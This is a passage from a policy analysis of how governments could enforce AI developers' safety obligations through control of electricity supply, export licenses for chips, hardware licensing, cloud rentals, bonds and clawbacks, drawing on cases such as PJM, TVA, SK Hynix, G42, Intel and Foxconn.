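A dispute over curtailment shows how narrow the federal power is. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centers. In August 2026 it proposed that new data centers that had not brought their own new generation should lose power first in a shortage. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026)). FERC objected that PJM would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed"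 (quoted in Gayed's *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (2026)). The decision left curtailment largely to the states (SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026)).

PJM had an engineering reason, since a customer that adds demand without adding supply makes a shortage worse. If that was not enough, a federal rule that made a data center first in line to lose power because its tenant had refused a model evaluation would have very little chance of succeeding.

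Customers can still agree to have their power cut. PJM is introducing "non-firm" services, under which a customer uses the grid only when it has spare capacity. The Troutman Energy Report (2026) explains that one of these services is temporary and lasts until the utility has finished the upgrades needed for full service. A developer on temporary service is still waiting for something valuable, but the wait ends when the upgrades are finished, whatever the developer's safety record.

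The grid operators filed their latest proposals on November 16, 2026. PJM wants to study requests from large customers and power plants together in a one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, new generation and clearer costs, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

These reforms mostly do not affect customers that already have service. FERC wrote that it did not intend to disrupt existing commercial arrangements. PJM's rejected plan covered only new data centers, and the Ohio tariff and the strictest part of the Texas law have the same limit. Regulators may have the legal power to change terms later, but a company that connects early can reasonably expect to keep its original terms.

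### Safety breaches and utility law

In most of the United States, a utility has a monopoly in its area and, in return, a duty to serve anyone there who accepts its approved terms. It can refuse or disconnect a customer only on recognized grounds. Kentucky's grounds, which are typical, include unpaid bills, dangerous conditions, theft of power and breaking the utility's approved rules. Courts have generally not let a utility cut off a customer over a dispute unrelated to the service.

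Utilities also may not discriminate unduly between customers. They can treat customers differently for relevant reasons, such as the cost of serving them or the time of day they use power. If two 500-megawatt data centers put the same strain on the grid but only one hosts an untested model, that difference probably wouldn't justify cutting off only that one under ordinary utility law.

Kentucky law lets a utility classify customers by several criteria, including what they use electricity for, so a utility could conceivably create a special class for data centers that train frontier models. If the approved rules for that class required a current security certificate, breaking them would be a recognized ground for disconnection. However, the state commission would have to accept that a certificate was a reasonable condition of electric service. The commission's authority covers utilities' rates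 and service, and a court might well decide that model security falls outside it.

A legislature could settle the matter by statute, as Congress has done in a similar case with telephones. Under the Wire Act of 1961, a telephone company must cut off a line after a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing that the line is being used for illegal gambling. The company isn't liable for obeying, and the customer can challenge the decision in court. A law on AI could work the same way, with a testing body certifying a serious breach and the utility then cutting off power. The utility would not have to judge the breach itself, since it has neither the staff nor a commercial reason to do so.

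Governments that own utilities have sometimes acted more directly. In August 2020 Los Angeles, which owns its water and power department, cut off utility service to a rented house in the Hollywood Hills after its tenants held large parties in breach of pandemic rules. The shutoff was unrelated to the house's electricity use. A city would lose far more by cutting off a data center that pays millions of dollars in local taxes.

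The table shows who could use electricity against a developer that breaks a safety obligation.

| Body | Its power over the supply | Could it act on a safety breach today? |
|---|---|---|
| State utility commission | Approves retail prices, contracts and grounds for disconnection | Doubtful without a new law |
| Private or cooperative utility | Delivers the power and can switch it off | Only on grounds in its approved terms |
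| Regional grid operator | Orders cuts when the grid is short of power | No |
| FERC | Regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales | Almost certainly not |
| Tennessee Valley Authority | Sells federal power on terms its board sets | Possibly, if its contract provides for it |

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is the most promising of these because it is a federal corporation that sets its own prices, without approval from FERC or a state commission. The TVA Act lets the TVA's board write into power contracts any terms it considers necessary or desirable for the Act's purposes, and cancel a contract if the buyer breaks them. Those purposes include national defense, which might cover protecting model weights from foreign intelligence services. The board must also approve each new customer above 100 megawatts. In November 2024 it approved 150 megawatts for the AI company xAI in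 Memphis.

The city of Oak Ridge distributes TVA's power, so a safety condition would normally have to be written into two contracts to bind the site owner and a third to bind the developer. TVA could shorten this chain by supplying the site directly, as it does for some large industrial customers. The president appoints TVA's board and removed several members in 2025, so a developer could reasonably expect enforcement to change with the administration.

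### Dedicated generation at Paducah

A company that brings its own power plant may depend less on the utility. The Paducah project in Kentucky has dedicated generation but stays connected to the public grid. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a 1.8-gigawatt campus with 2 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage. The department expects construction to finish in 2031, while Tamborrino gives 2032.

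Several organizations control parts of the supply. Brookfield, an investment firm, will develop and operate the campus. NextEra Energy will build and own the power plants and batteries. Big Rivers, a cooperative, will provide wholesale electricity, and Jackson Purchase, a smaller cooperative, will provide retail service. The power agreement still needed approval from Kentucky's utility commission when the department announced the project in July 2026. The department controls the land but does not directly control the electricity.

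The generation exceeds the campus's needs by only 200 megawatts. If a large gas unit broke down, the campus would have to rely on the batteries or the rest of the grid. Because the campus will buy retail service from a regulated cooperative, the state commission will still have a say in the terms, even though the plants are new and nearby. If Brookfield owned the plants and ran them behind its own meter, cutting the grid connection might remove only the campus's backup power.

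The commission has the most leverage while the agreement is awaiting approval. If it had the authority and wanted to use it, it could ask for a clause letting the cooperative reduce supply after an official finding of a safety breach. The public reasons for the project are jobs, cheaper electricity and winning the AI race, so the commission would be asking for something none of the partners has offered.

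Big Rivers has particular reason to fear losing a large customer. In 2012 and 2013, the owners of two aluminum smelters that used about two-thirds of its power gave notice to end their contracts. The cooperative lost much of its revenue, and the state commission let it raise prices for its remaining customers. The Paducah campus would need more than twice as much power as both smelters together. Minimum payments could protect Big Rivers if the campus closed, but its managers would probably still oppose any sanction that might close the campus.

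The grid connection makes a sanction less wasteful, though. If the campus had to use less power, NextEra could sell the surplus elsewhere as far as the transmission lines allowed, whereas a fully isolated power plant would have nowhere else to send its output. Other customers would benefit in a region short of electricity, such as PJM's, where the auction for 2028–29 secured 6.8 gigawatts less capacity than the grid needed, according to Gayed.

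Storage and backup generators also affect how long a power cut must last before it stops the computers. If Paducah's batteries could run for four hours at full output, which is common for grid batteries, they could supply the whole campus for almost six hours. The Army's sites must have 14 days of backup power, so a cut shorter than that might not stop the computers. The requirement makes sense for a military base, but it removes much of the leverage the Army might otherwise have had through the grid.

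### Disconnection and smaller measures

Threatening to disconnect a large data center completely is no more credible than threatening to end its lease, and disconnecting it can be dangerous. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to their backup systems at once, removing 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid within seconds. Operators had to act quickly to keep the voltage from rising too far. Texas has since adopted rules to keep data centers connected during disturbances and prevent cascading blackouts (Webb (2026), in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). A utility that cut power to enforce a safety obligation would therefore have to warn the grid operator first and reduce the supply in steps.

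A price increase avoids that danger. Electricity is cheap compared with the chips, but a surcharge only has to exceed the cost of compliance, which doesn't necessarily grow with the number of chips. In the performance bond example, the sanction had to be at least $250 million. A campus that draws 1.8 gigawatts around the clock at $60 per megawatt-hour spends about $946 million a year on electricity, so a 30% surcharge would be enough, adding $284 million. For a site with 100,000 H100 chips and a yearly electricity bill of $56 million, the surcharge would have to be nearly 450%.

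Site owners usually pass electricity costs on to their tenants, so a surcharge for poor model security would reach the developer more reliably than the loss of a ground lease. But utility prices have to reflect the cost of service. Because this surcharge wouldn't, it would in effect be a fine, and a statute would have to authorize it. Collecting it through the electricity bill would help only if the utility could disconnect a customer for not paying it, and many states don't allow disconnection over charges for anything other than utility service.

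Delaying an expansion may be the best of these measures. Suppose a developer already has the chips for another 200 megawatts and is waiting for the power. If each chip and its cooling need 1.4 kilowatts, the expansion would hold about 143,000 chips. At $31 a day for each idle chip, the delay costs $4.4 million a day and reaches $250 million in about eight weeks. The existing part of the data center keeps running, so customers keep their services and the utility keeps its current revenue.

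Withholding extra capacity gives the utility leverage only if it has not already promised that capacity. Under a tariff like AEP Ohio's, a customer signs up for its full capacity at the start and pays for most of it, so it could fairly complain if the utility held some back. The contract would therefore have to attach the safety condition to each increase from the beginning. The leverage also disappears once the operator has all the power it wants, just as an agency loses its leverage once it has released its last plot of land.

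A power limit written into the ground lease could last longer. Utility law restricts what a utility may do to its customer, but a site owner can promise its landlord that it will use less electricity. The lease could require the owner to cut the developer's power use by half within a week of an official finding of a serious breach, and to restore it when the developer complies. Customers on PJM's flexible services already have to install controls that keep them within an agreed limit, so the equipment exists. The utility's meter would show whether the owner had made the cut, and under terms like Ohio's the utility would still collect its minimum payment. If the owner refused, the agency would have to ask a court to enforce the promise, but it would be asking for a temporary reduction instead of an eviction.

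## Export licenses and the replacement of chips

Chips age much faster than buildings or power lines. A developer that already has its land and grid connection must still buy new chips every few years, and a government that controls the supply could block the next purchase if the developer breaks a safety obligation.

Export licenses give the U.S. government leverage mainly over data centers abroad, though some of those serve American developers. Companies that buy chips for data centers inside the United States ordinarily need no export license. Even the strict rule for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country covers only destinations outside the United States, according to a trade lawyers' note, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). If chips last five years, OpenAI's planned data center in Ohio will need about four sets during its 20-year lease,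 and none of them will need an export license.

### What a license allows

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licenses. Its regulation *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses* limits each license to the items, uses and parties described in the application, and BIS can add conditions. The applicant, usually the seller, must tell the buyer and the final user which conditions apply to them. A license generally lasts four years unless BIS sets another period.

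License conditions can be detailed. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for sales of certain advanced chips to China, which BIS had previously presumed it would refuse. Under the terms in the Federal Register, a seller can ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to American customers. The buyer must also screen its own customers so that banned parties can't use the chips remotely.

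A duty to protect model weights would fit easily into such a list. It would also be easier to justify there than in an electricity tariff, because export controls exist to serve national security and foreign policy.

BIS can change a license far more easily than a landlord can change a lease. Under *§ 750.8 Revocation or suspension of licenses*, every license is "subject to revision, suspension, or revocation, in whole or in part, without notice". BIS said in its *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2011) that it doesn't have to find a violation first and may revoke a license for foreign policy reasons. Some exporters rely on license exceptions, which let them ship without applying for a license, but BIS can withdraw these exceptions too under the eCFR's *§ 764.6 Protective administrative measures*.

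A license is a permission, not a contract, so a company that loses one usually can't claim damages as the savings institutions did. Federal law also exempts export control decisions from most of the usual court review of agency action. Judges let the suspended offshore wind farms resume work within weeks, but a chip buyer would be much less likely to get a license back through the courts.

Revoking a license stops only future shipments, however. In May 2024 the Commerce Department revoked licenses that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell certain chips to Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Huawei could no longer buy those chips, but it kept the ones it had.

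The regulations still apply to American chips after they arrive. The owner may need a license to resell them or send them to another country, but normally doesn't need one to keep running them. If the owner breaks a condition of the original license, the US government can fine it up to twice the value of the transaction or cut it off from American exports. On a $1 billion shipment, the fine could reach $2 billion, five times the performance bond in the earlier example, if the government could collect it from a foreign company.

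### How long chips last

Company accounts give one estimate of how long servers remain useful. Microsoft and Alphabet have been spreading the cost of their servers over six years, and Meta lengthened its period to five and a half years in January 2025. Amazon cut the expected life of some servers from six years to five that year because AI hardware was improving so quickly. These figures are managers' judgments, and assuming a longer life raises current reported profits.

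During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times, according to Meta's 2024 paper on the models. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would develop a fault each year, although a faulty chip doesn't always need replacing.

Most chips probably become obsolete before they break. Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, and a site with a fixed power supply can do more work with newer chips. But how soon a chip becomes obsolete depends on the task. In late 2025 a Google executive said the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still fully used. Chips that old would be a poor choice for training a frontier model, but they can still run smaller models for customers. Five years is a reasonable guess at a chip's useful life for a frontier developer, but it may be too short for a developer that only wants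 to keep an existing model in service.

### What a refusal would cost

Suppose a developer has $30 billion of chips in a foreign data center and replaces a fifth of them every year. It then needs licenses for about $6 billion of new chips a year. All figures in this example are invented.

If the government refuses one year's purchase, the developer keeps the $6 billion it would have spent and loses the profit on the chips. If the chips would have earned $7.8 billion over their life, after running costs, the refusal costs the developer $1.8 billion. Assuming the same compliance cost of $100 million a year and 50% chance of detection as before, the developer has reason to comply if it sees at least an 11% chance that the government would act on a breach. The equivalent figure was 50% for the bond and only 1% for the threat to terminate the lease, but hardly anyone would believe that threat.

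The loss would affect the developer gradually. The table assumes that a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year and that the developer retires its chips after five years whether or not it can replace them.

| Years of refusal | Computing power left, compared with the start | Compared with what it would have had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 65% |
| 2 | 78% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 22% |

A year after a government refuses to license new chips, the developer still has nine-tenths of its computing power, because the chips it retires are its oldest and weakest. But a rival that started with the same amount and kept buying now has about one and a half times as much. Refusal is therefore a serious threat to a developer in a race, but a mild one if the developer is content with its current models. It also does not stop a dangerous model that is already running at the site.

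Real purchases are less regular than this. If the developer had bought all $30 billion of chips at once, it would need little more than spares until the fifth year, and the government would have almost nothing to withhold for most of that time. A developer that expects a refusal can get the same protection by buying early. A license that limits the quantity as well as the time therefore gives the government more leverage.

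### Chip factories in China

The United States has already replaced an open-ended permission with yearly approvals for foreign-owned chip factories in China. These factories need American tools and parts much as a data center needs chips.

South Korea's SK Hynix agreed in 2020 to buy Intel's memory-chip factory in Dalian, China, for $9 billion. It took control shortly before the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to advanced factories in China, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The US government at first exempted foreign-owned factories. In 2023 it expanded SK Hynix's standing authorization, which let suppliers ship equipment without a separate license for each shipment. Samsung had a similar authorization for its Chinese factory, and Taiwan's TSMC later got one for its plant in Nanjing.

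In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the Korean companies' authorizations, and it soon did the same for TSMC's. All three authorizations ended on December 31, 2025, and each company received an annual license for 2026. The new licenses limit quantities and do not allow equipment for expanding the factories or upgrading their technology (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*).

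The companies had sunk billions of dollars into these factories on the understanding that equipment would keep coming. Once they had to renew the permission every year, they were exposed to the hold-up Vernon described, although the leverage belonged to the US government and not to China, where the factories were.

The approvals for 2027 have not been routine. In early November 2026, SK Hynix was still negotiating a license for the equipment it needs to maintain its Dalian factory. It also wanted tools to fill an empty production hall there. According to AsiaOne, the Commerce Department had neither approved nor formally refused the tools for the empty hall, but Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, maintained that the United States did not want to let more tools into China for expansion.

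SK Hynix could offer investment in the United States in return. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to invest about $45 billion in two factories in New York, and the company argues that it needs revenue from a larger Dalian plant to help pay for them. Foreign oil companies used their future investments as leverage against Canada in the same way.

The yearly system has also changed what the companies buy. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both are raising equipment spending at their Chinese plants through 2027 as access to Western tools becomes less predictable. Samsung says it is modernizing in close contact with Washington, according to Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026). The Thai news outlet Bangkokbiznews (2026) reports that both companies have been testing Chinese tools that cost 20–30% less than Western ones, in case the United States tightens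 its rules on sales and repairs.

A data center owner facing yearly chip licenses would presumably do the same, buying early where it could and testing Huawei's chips. The United States would lose less leverage the further those chips lag behind the licensed ones. A developer that needs the best hardware to keep up with its rivals can't switch as easily as one that runs older models.

### The UAE and Saudi approvals

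The United Arab Emirates (UAE) got access to American chips in steps. In May 2025 the US and UAE governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. It included a 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' alert *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

That autumn, the Commerce Department reportedly approved the first Nvidia sales under the deal, several billion dollars' worth of chips for American companies' projects in the UAE. The UAE had committed to invest a matching amount in the United States. The US government could check an investment far more easily than a security practice, and if each new batch of chips required more investment, it could stop approving sales as soon as the investment stopped.

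In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to two Gulf companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. According to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor compliance continuously. The statement does not detail the requirements.

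Licensing only 35,000 chips in the first batch left BIS in a good position to enforce conditions. Even at a high estimate of 4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would use 140 megawatts, or 14% of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. G42 would want many more chips, and BIS could review how G42 had handled the first batch before licensing the next.

Eight months later the US government gave up much of that position. A rule published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* took effect on July 10, 2026, and lets approved buyers in the UAE receive advanced chips without a license. It approves UAE government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies (including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI) and their subsidiaries. The rule doesn't cover Humain.

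The entries for these companies do not limit quantity or require the companies to protect model weights. The security conditions on the first 35,000 chips presumably still apply, but later chips come without a license that could carry conditions. General rules against diverting chips to banned users remain, and the two governments may have agreed on safeguards elsewhere.

For G42 and Core42, the access ends automatically on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. According to the explanation published with the rule, they must apply for approval if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule doesn't define this phrase. It could mean moving the headquarters, registering a company in Delaware or selling a majority of the shares to Americans, and these would have very different effects on who controls the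 chips.

The American companies' access has no end date. BIS could remove a company from the list by amending the rule, without first asking for public comments. But it would have to decide to act against a major American company, while the two Emirati companies lose their access if BIS does nothing.

Automatic expiry therefore changes *q*, the chance that the grantor imposes a sanction after detecting a breach. Suppose officials are so busy or reluctant that they decide only one case in ten. Then *q* is 10% if ending a company's access takes a decision, and 90% if extending it does. An expiry date would also have helped with the hydropower licenses, where a court found that the regulator did not have to use its reopener clauses.

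If officials failed to act on nine applications out of ten, even a developer with a perfect compliance record would usually lose its chips, and would have little reason to keep that record. The UAE rule addresses this by giving the Secretary of Commerce 30 days to decide on a request for approval. This deadline protects applicants from delay but would be too short for a new security audit, so the evidence would have to exist already. BIS says it will consider an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", which could include its record on safety.

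The rule's larger weakness is that the two companies can buy as many chips as sellers will supply before the expiry date. If G42 could get five years' worth in nine months, losing its access would do it little harm for some time. The annual licenses for the Chinese factories prevent this by limiting quantity.

### Data centers that already have their chips

In November 2026 BIS tried to control what some foreign data centers do with chips they already own. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad because they can't buy the chips.

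Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 H100s. Recommendation systems run by online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

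The requirement also applies when a data center later changes its customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this holds even if whoever has the chips took no part in the original sale. BIS could in principle use the same technique for safety by treating a change from secure to insecure operation as a new use that needs a license. It would have to define "insecure" as precisely as it has defined a significant amount of computing power.

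Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily remove chips from a building in Malaysia, so it threatens to restrict later shipments instead. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, which may be another reason to rely on future sales.

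The first responses to the deadline will give some evidence of how much the threat of withholding the next shipment influences sites. A site that earns most of its income from Chinese customers might keep those customers and run its current chips until they wear out. A site that plans to expand would lose much more if the shipment were withheld.

The same rule requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter files certain reports. BIS could make such an exemption depend on a safety obligation too, which would give an American developer with sites in Singapore a reason to comply. So far, BIS has instead reduced controls on model weights. The rule formally ended most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced, including its export category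 for model weights.

### Chips that need periodic authorization

A government would have more leverage if chips stopped working without its continued approval. Researchers have proposed building this requirement into the hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) discusses such controls, and a RAND report (Kulp et al., 2024) describes a version called offline licensing.

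In this design, each chip has its own identity and a built-in key for checking digital signatures. A licensing body signs a file that allows one chip to do a set amount of computation. The chip checks the signature and deducts the computation it does from this allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner loads a new file. The owner can carry the file into the building, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. The chip must record which files it has used so that nobody can load the same one twice. Some of this technology is already familiar from Intel server processors sold with features that customers can unlock later by buying a license.

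Stopping a developer's existing chips would enforce a safety obligation faster than refusing it new ones. Refusing new chips deprives the developer with the $30 billion fleet of a fifth of its hardware over a year. Stopping its chips idles the whole fleet, which costs about $16.4 million a day. After about fifteen days, the loss reaches $250 million, the smallest bond that would have kept the developer compliant. A licensing body could also reduce the chips to 80% of their normal speed and lower the limit every week, which would do less damage and make the threat more credible. Unlike an export license, these controls would work in Ohio as well as in Abu Dhabi if Congress required them or the government made them a condition of a lease.

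The biggest technical problem is that the owner holds the chip for years and can open the package, interfere with the counter or look for errors in the code. An owner working with a capable government will also have good laboratories. Even a design that resisted such attacks would cover only new chips, so it would take about five years to spread through a fleet.

The body's signing key would also be a valuable target. A thief could use it to authorize smuggled chips, and an attacker who blocked new authorizations could shut down hospitals and banks that relied on the affected computers. Splitting the key among several organizations would make theft harder, and authorizations that last for months would leave time to recover from an attack. But if authorizations last six months, refusing to renew them would be too slow a response to a breach of the safety conditions that needs action within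 a week.

Nvidia opposes controls of this kind. In August 2025 it wrote that building kill switches and backdoors into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied installing. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest here, but the incident shows that suspicion alone can threaten sales.

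Buyers also have good reason to worry about hold-up, because a government that can stop a $30 billion fleet of chips on safety grounds can also stop it during a trade dispute. The government could reassure them by listing in advance the breaches that justify refusing a license and having an independent body decide whether a breach has occurred. A foreign government would still have to believe that Washington would respect that body's decision.

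### Renting computing power instead of selling chips

A simpler way to keep control is to rent out computing power instead of selling chips. An American cloud company could own the chips, in the United States or abroad, and close a foreign developer's account within minutes if the developer broke a safety obligation. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies check the identity of their largest AI customers, somewhat as banks do, and work with the government to restrict those that pose a risk.

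Cutting off a renter also wastes less than stopping a fleet of chips that someone has bought, because the cloud company can rent the same chips to another customer. The public side therefore loses little by acting, which gives the developer more reason to believe that it would. But the developer also loses less if another cloud company will accept it as a customer, so providers would have to share information about breaches or follow a common rule.

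Until November 2026 the U.S. government had little authority over such rentals. In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS took the position that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to a law firm's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position for large Chinese customers but does not affect most other renters. The government would therefore need a wider rule, or a condition in the cloud company's own chip license, to make a French or Emirati developer accept a safety obligation.

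Closing a developer's account wouldn't recover a model it had already trained on rented chips. The developer can usually download the weights and run them elsewhere, unless the rental terms keep them on the provider's machines. Few developers would agree to such terms, because that would give another company control of their most valuable asset.

Many governments also want computing power that no foreign country can switch off. In May 2025, after the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court, but the report strengthened European demands for independence from American technology. Some of these customers would buy American chips but wouldn't rent them, and a rule that allowed only rentals could lead them to buy from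 Huawei instead, though it is hard to estimate how many would. Nvidia would lose fewer sales than the customers' complaints might suggest, since cloud companies would have to buy chips to serve the customers who did rent.

If the cloud company put the chips in the United States, it would have to compete with every other data center for scarce electricity. Putting them abroad would expose it to the kind of hold-up that Vernon described. A host government that took over the building would get the chips inside, but the United States could refuse to license their replacements.

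## Clawbacks, bonds and staged payments

A government can take money from a developer without shutting down its computers. It therefore keeps the rent, tax revenue or AI services whose loss makes it reluctant to cut off land, power or chips. But it has to collect the money, and how hard that is depends mostly on who holds it when the breach occurs.

### Who holds the money

| Device | Who holds the money at the time of a breach | What the grantor has to do |
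|---|---|---|
| Clawback | The recipient | Demand repayment, and sue if the recipient refuses |
| Performance bond or escrow | A third party, such as an insurer or a bank | Show the third party that it must pay |
| Staged payment | The grantor | Refuse the next payment |
| Tax exemption renewed each year | The grantor | Refuse to renew it |

A government usually has to prove a breach to recover money it has already paid, but it can require the company to prove compliance before it pays. This difference matters a lot with AI developers because they control most of the evidence. Missing security logs, for example, make a clawback harder to win but give the government a good reason to withhold a payment.

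A clawback also fails if the recipient has gone bankrupt, since the government then has to claim the money alongside the other creditors. A bond or an escrow account protects against this because the company doesn't hold the money.

### What a clawback could recover

A clawback can recover little from a developer that pays market rent and funds its own buildings, because that developer has received little public cash. An Air Force lease at market rent, for example, would contain no discount to recover. Even if an agency charged $2 million a year less than the market rate, a clawback after ten years would bring in only $20 million, while the developer in the running example saves $100 million a year by not complying.

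The agency could write a larger sum into the lease, but American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed payment disproportionate to the loss the parties could have expected from a breach. A clawback therefore has to recover something worth more than cheap rent, such as a loan or tax relief. President Trump's 2025 order on data centers offers both.

A loan gives the government less leverage than its size suggests. If the government lends $1 billion at 4% and a bank would charge 7%, the company saves $30 million a year. If the government demands early repayment, the company loses that saving and has to find another lender. The demand becomes a serious threat only if no bank will replace the loan.

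Tax relief can be worth much more. In a state with a 6% sales tax, an exemption would save the developer in the export license example $1.8 billion on its first $30 billion of chips and $360 million a year on the $6 billion of replacements. But the state grants this relief, while a federal agency may own the land and set the safety obligation. The state could pass a law ending the exemption when the federal agency certifies a breach.

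If the developer has received neither a loan nor tax relief, the agency needs a bond.

### The CHIPS Act

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to encourage companies to build chip factories and related plants in the United States. It combines staged payments with clawbacks.

Companies generally receive the money after proving they have reached a milestone, such as finishing a building or installing equipment. GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), an audit for Congress, explains that the contracts include up to three kinds of date. Missing the anticipated date costs a company nothing. If it misses the due date, it loses the payment for that milestone. If it hasn't finished the whole project by the clawback date, the Commerce Department may demand the return of earlier payments.

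By April 2026 the Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion it had awarded, so it still held more than half. Companies had completed 24 milestones, all by their due dates. Another nine were behind schedule, but none of the unfinished ones had reached its due date, so the clawback for delay had not yet had a real test. The parties can also move the dates. Commerce let one company postpone all three kinds of date, and its two projects will now finish two years later than planned.

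Payments for construction run out when the factory opens. Congress relied on clawbacks to govern conduct after that. The U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives* bars a company that accepts an award from materially expanding its chipmaking capacity in China or another "foreign country of concern" for ten years, with the main exceptions for older types of chips. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions* applies the ban to the company's whole corporate group. A safety obligation would similarly need to cover the whole group, or a developer could avoid it by transferring an untested model to a sister company.

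A company that plans a significant expansion in one of these countries must notify the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to decide whether the expansion would break the agreement. If it would, the company has 45 days to prove that it has dropped the plan. If it does not, the Secretary must recover the full award unless the two sides agree on measures that reduce the risk to national security. A separate clawback covers joint research and technology licensing with certain foreign entities.

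The ten-year limit resembles a safety obligation because the company may receive all its money years before the duty ends. But these companies received large sums in cash, so the government has something to recover.

### Intel's award

Intel signed the contract for its $7.865 billion award in November 2024. By August 2025 the government had paid about $2.2 billion and still held the other $5.7 billion, most of which Intel could earn by reaching milestones at its plants in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. That month the government agreed to release the rest at once in exchange for shares. Intel put the government's stake at $8.9 billion, including $3.2 billion from a separate program to supply secure chips to the military.

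The contract amendment in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) removed the milestones, the reporting requirements, the government's share of any unexpectedly high profits and most of the other restrictions. It kept the clawback for unfinished projects but changed the definition of completion, so that all of Intel's projects would count as complete once it had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Intel certified that it had already done so. The amendment also let Intel use the $1.5 billion awarded for its Ohio project at its other sites, up to $3 billion per project.

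According to GAO, Commerce then treated all six projects as complete and stopped asking for progress reports on the old milestones. The statute lets the Secretary waive recovery for a delay only after formally finding that the company could not have foreseen or controlled the cause. Once Commerce counted the projects as complete, they no longer needed a waiver for delay.

The ten-year limit survived, as did the restrictions on foreign research partnerships and on how Intel could use the money. Intel still had to keep the commitments to workers and local communities that the statute requires. Nearly all the surviving terms had a basis in the statute, while most of what Commerce had negotiated for itself disappeared. An agency could likewise trade away a safety obligation that existed only in a lease. Congress would protect the obligation better by writing it into law and limiting the agency's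 power to waive it.

The exchange has gone well as an investment, with the stake worth about $44.6 billion in July 2026. But the government now has more to lose from a dispute with Intel. If an attempt to recover the award cut the share price by 10%, the stake would lose about $4.5 billion, more than half of what the government could get back.

### Foxconn in Wisconsin

In 2017 Wisconsin offered the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn up to $2.85 billion in tax credits over 15 years. In return, Foxconn was to invest $10 billion in an LCD screen factory and create 13,000 jobs, according to PBS Wisconsin's *How much smaller is the new contract between Wisconsin and Foxconn*. The state would pay cash for any credits that exceeded Foxconn's tax bill, but only after the company had hired and invested.

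Foxconn never built the factory it had promised. For 2019 it needed at least 520 eligible jobs to receive any credits but had 281, so the state paid nothing. The state had still not awarded any credits when the two sides rewrote the contract in April 2021.

| | 2017 contract | 2021 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum tax credits | $2.85 billion | $80 million |
| Promised investment | $10 billion | $672 million |
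| Promised jobs | 13,000 | 1,454 |
| Maximum credits per promised job | About $219,000 | About $55,000 |

The new contract also let the state recover all the credits if Foxconn defaulted, whereas the old one allowed varying levels of recovery, according to FOX6 News' *Details of new Foxconn, Wisconsin tax credit and jobs deal*. By the end of 2024, Foxconn had invested nearly $717 million, created 1,242 jobs and qualified for $62.9 million in credits, according to WEDC (2025), the state's economic development agency. In November 2025, the agency raised the maximum credits to $96 million in return for more jobs and investment.

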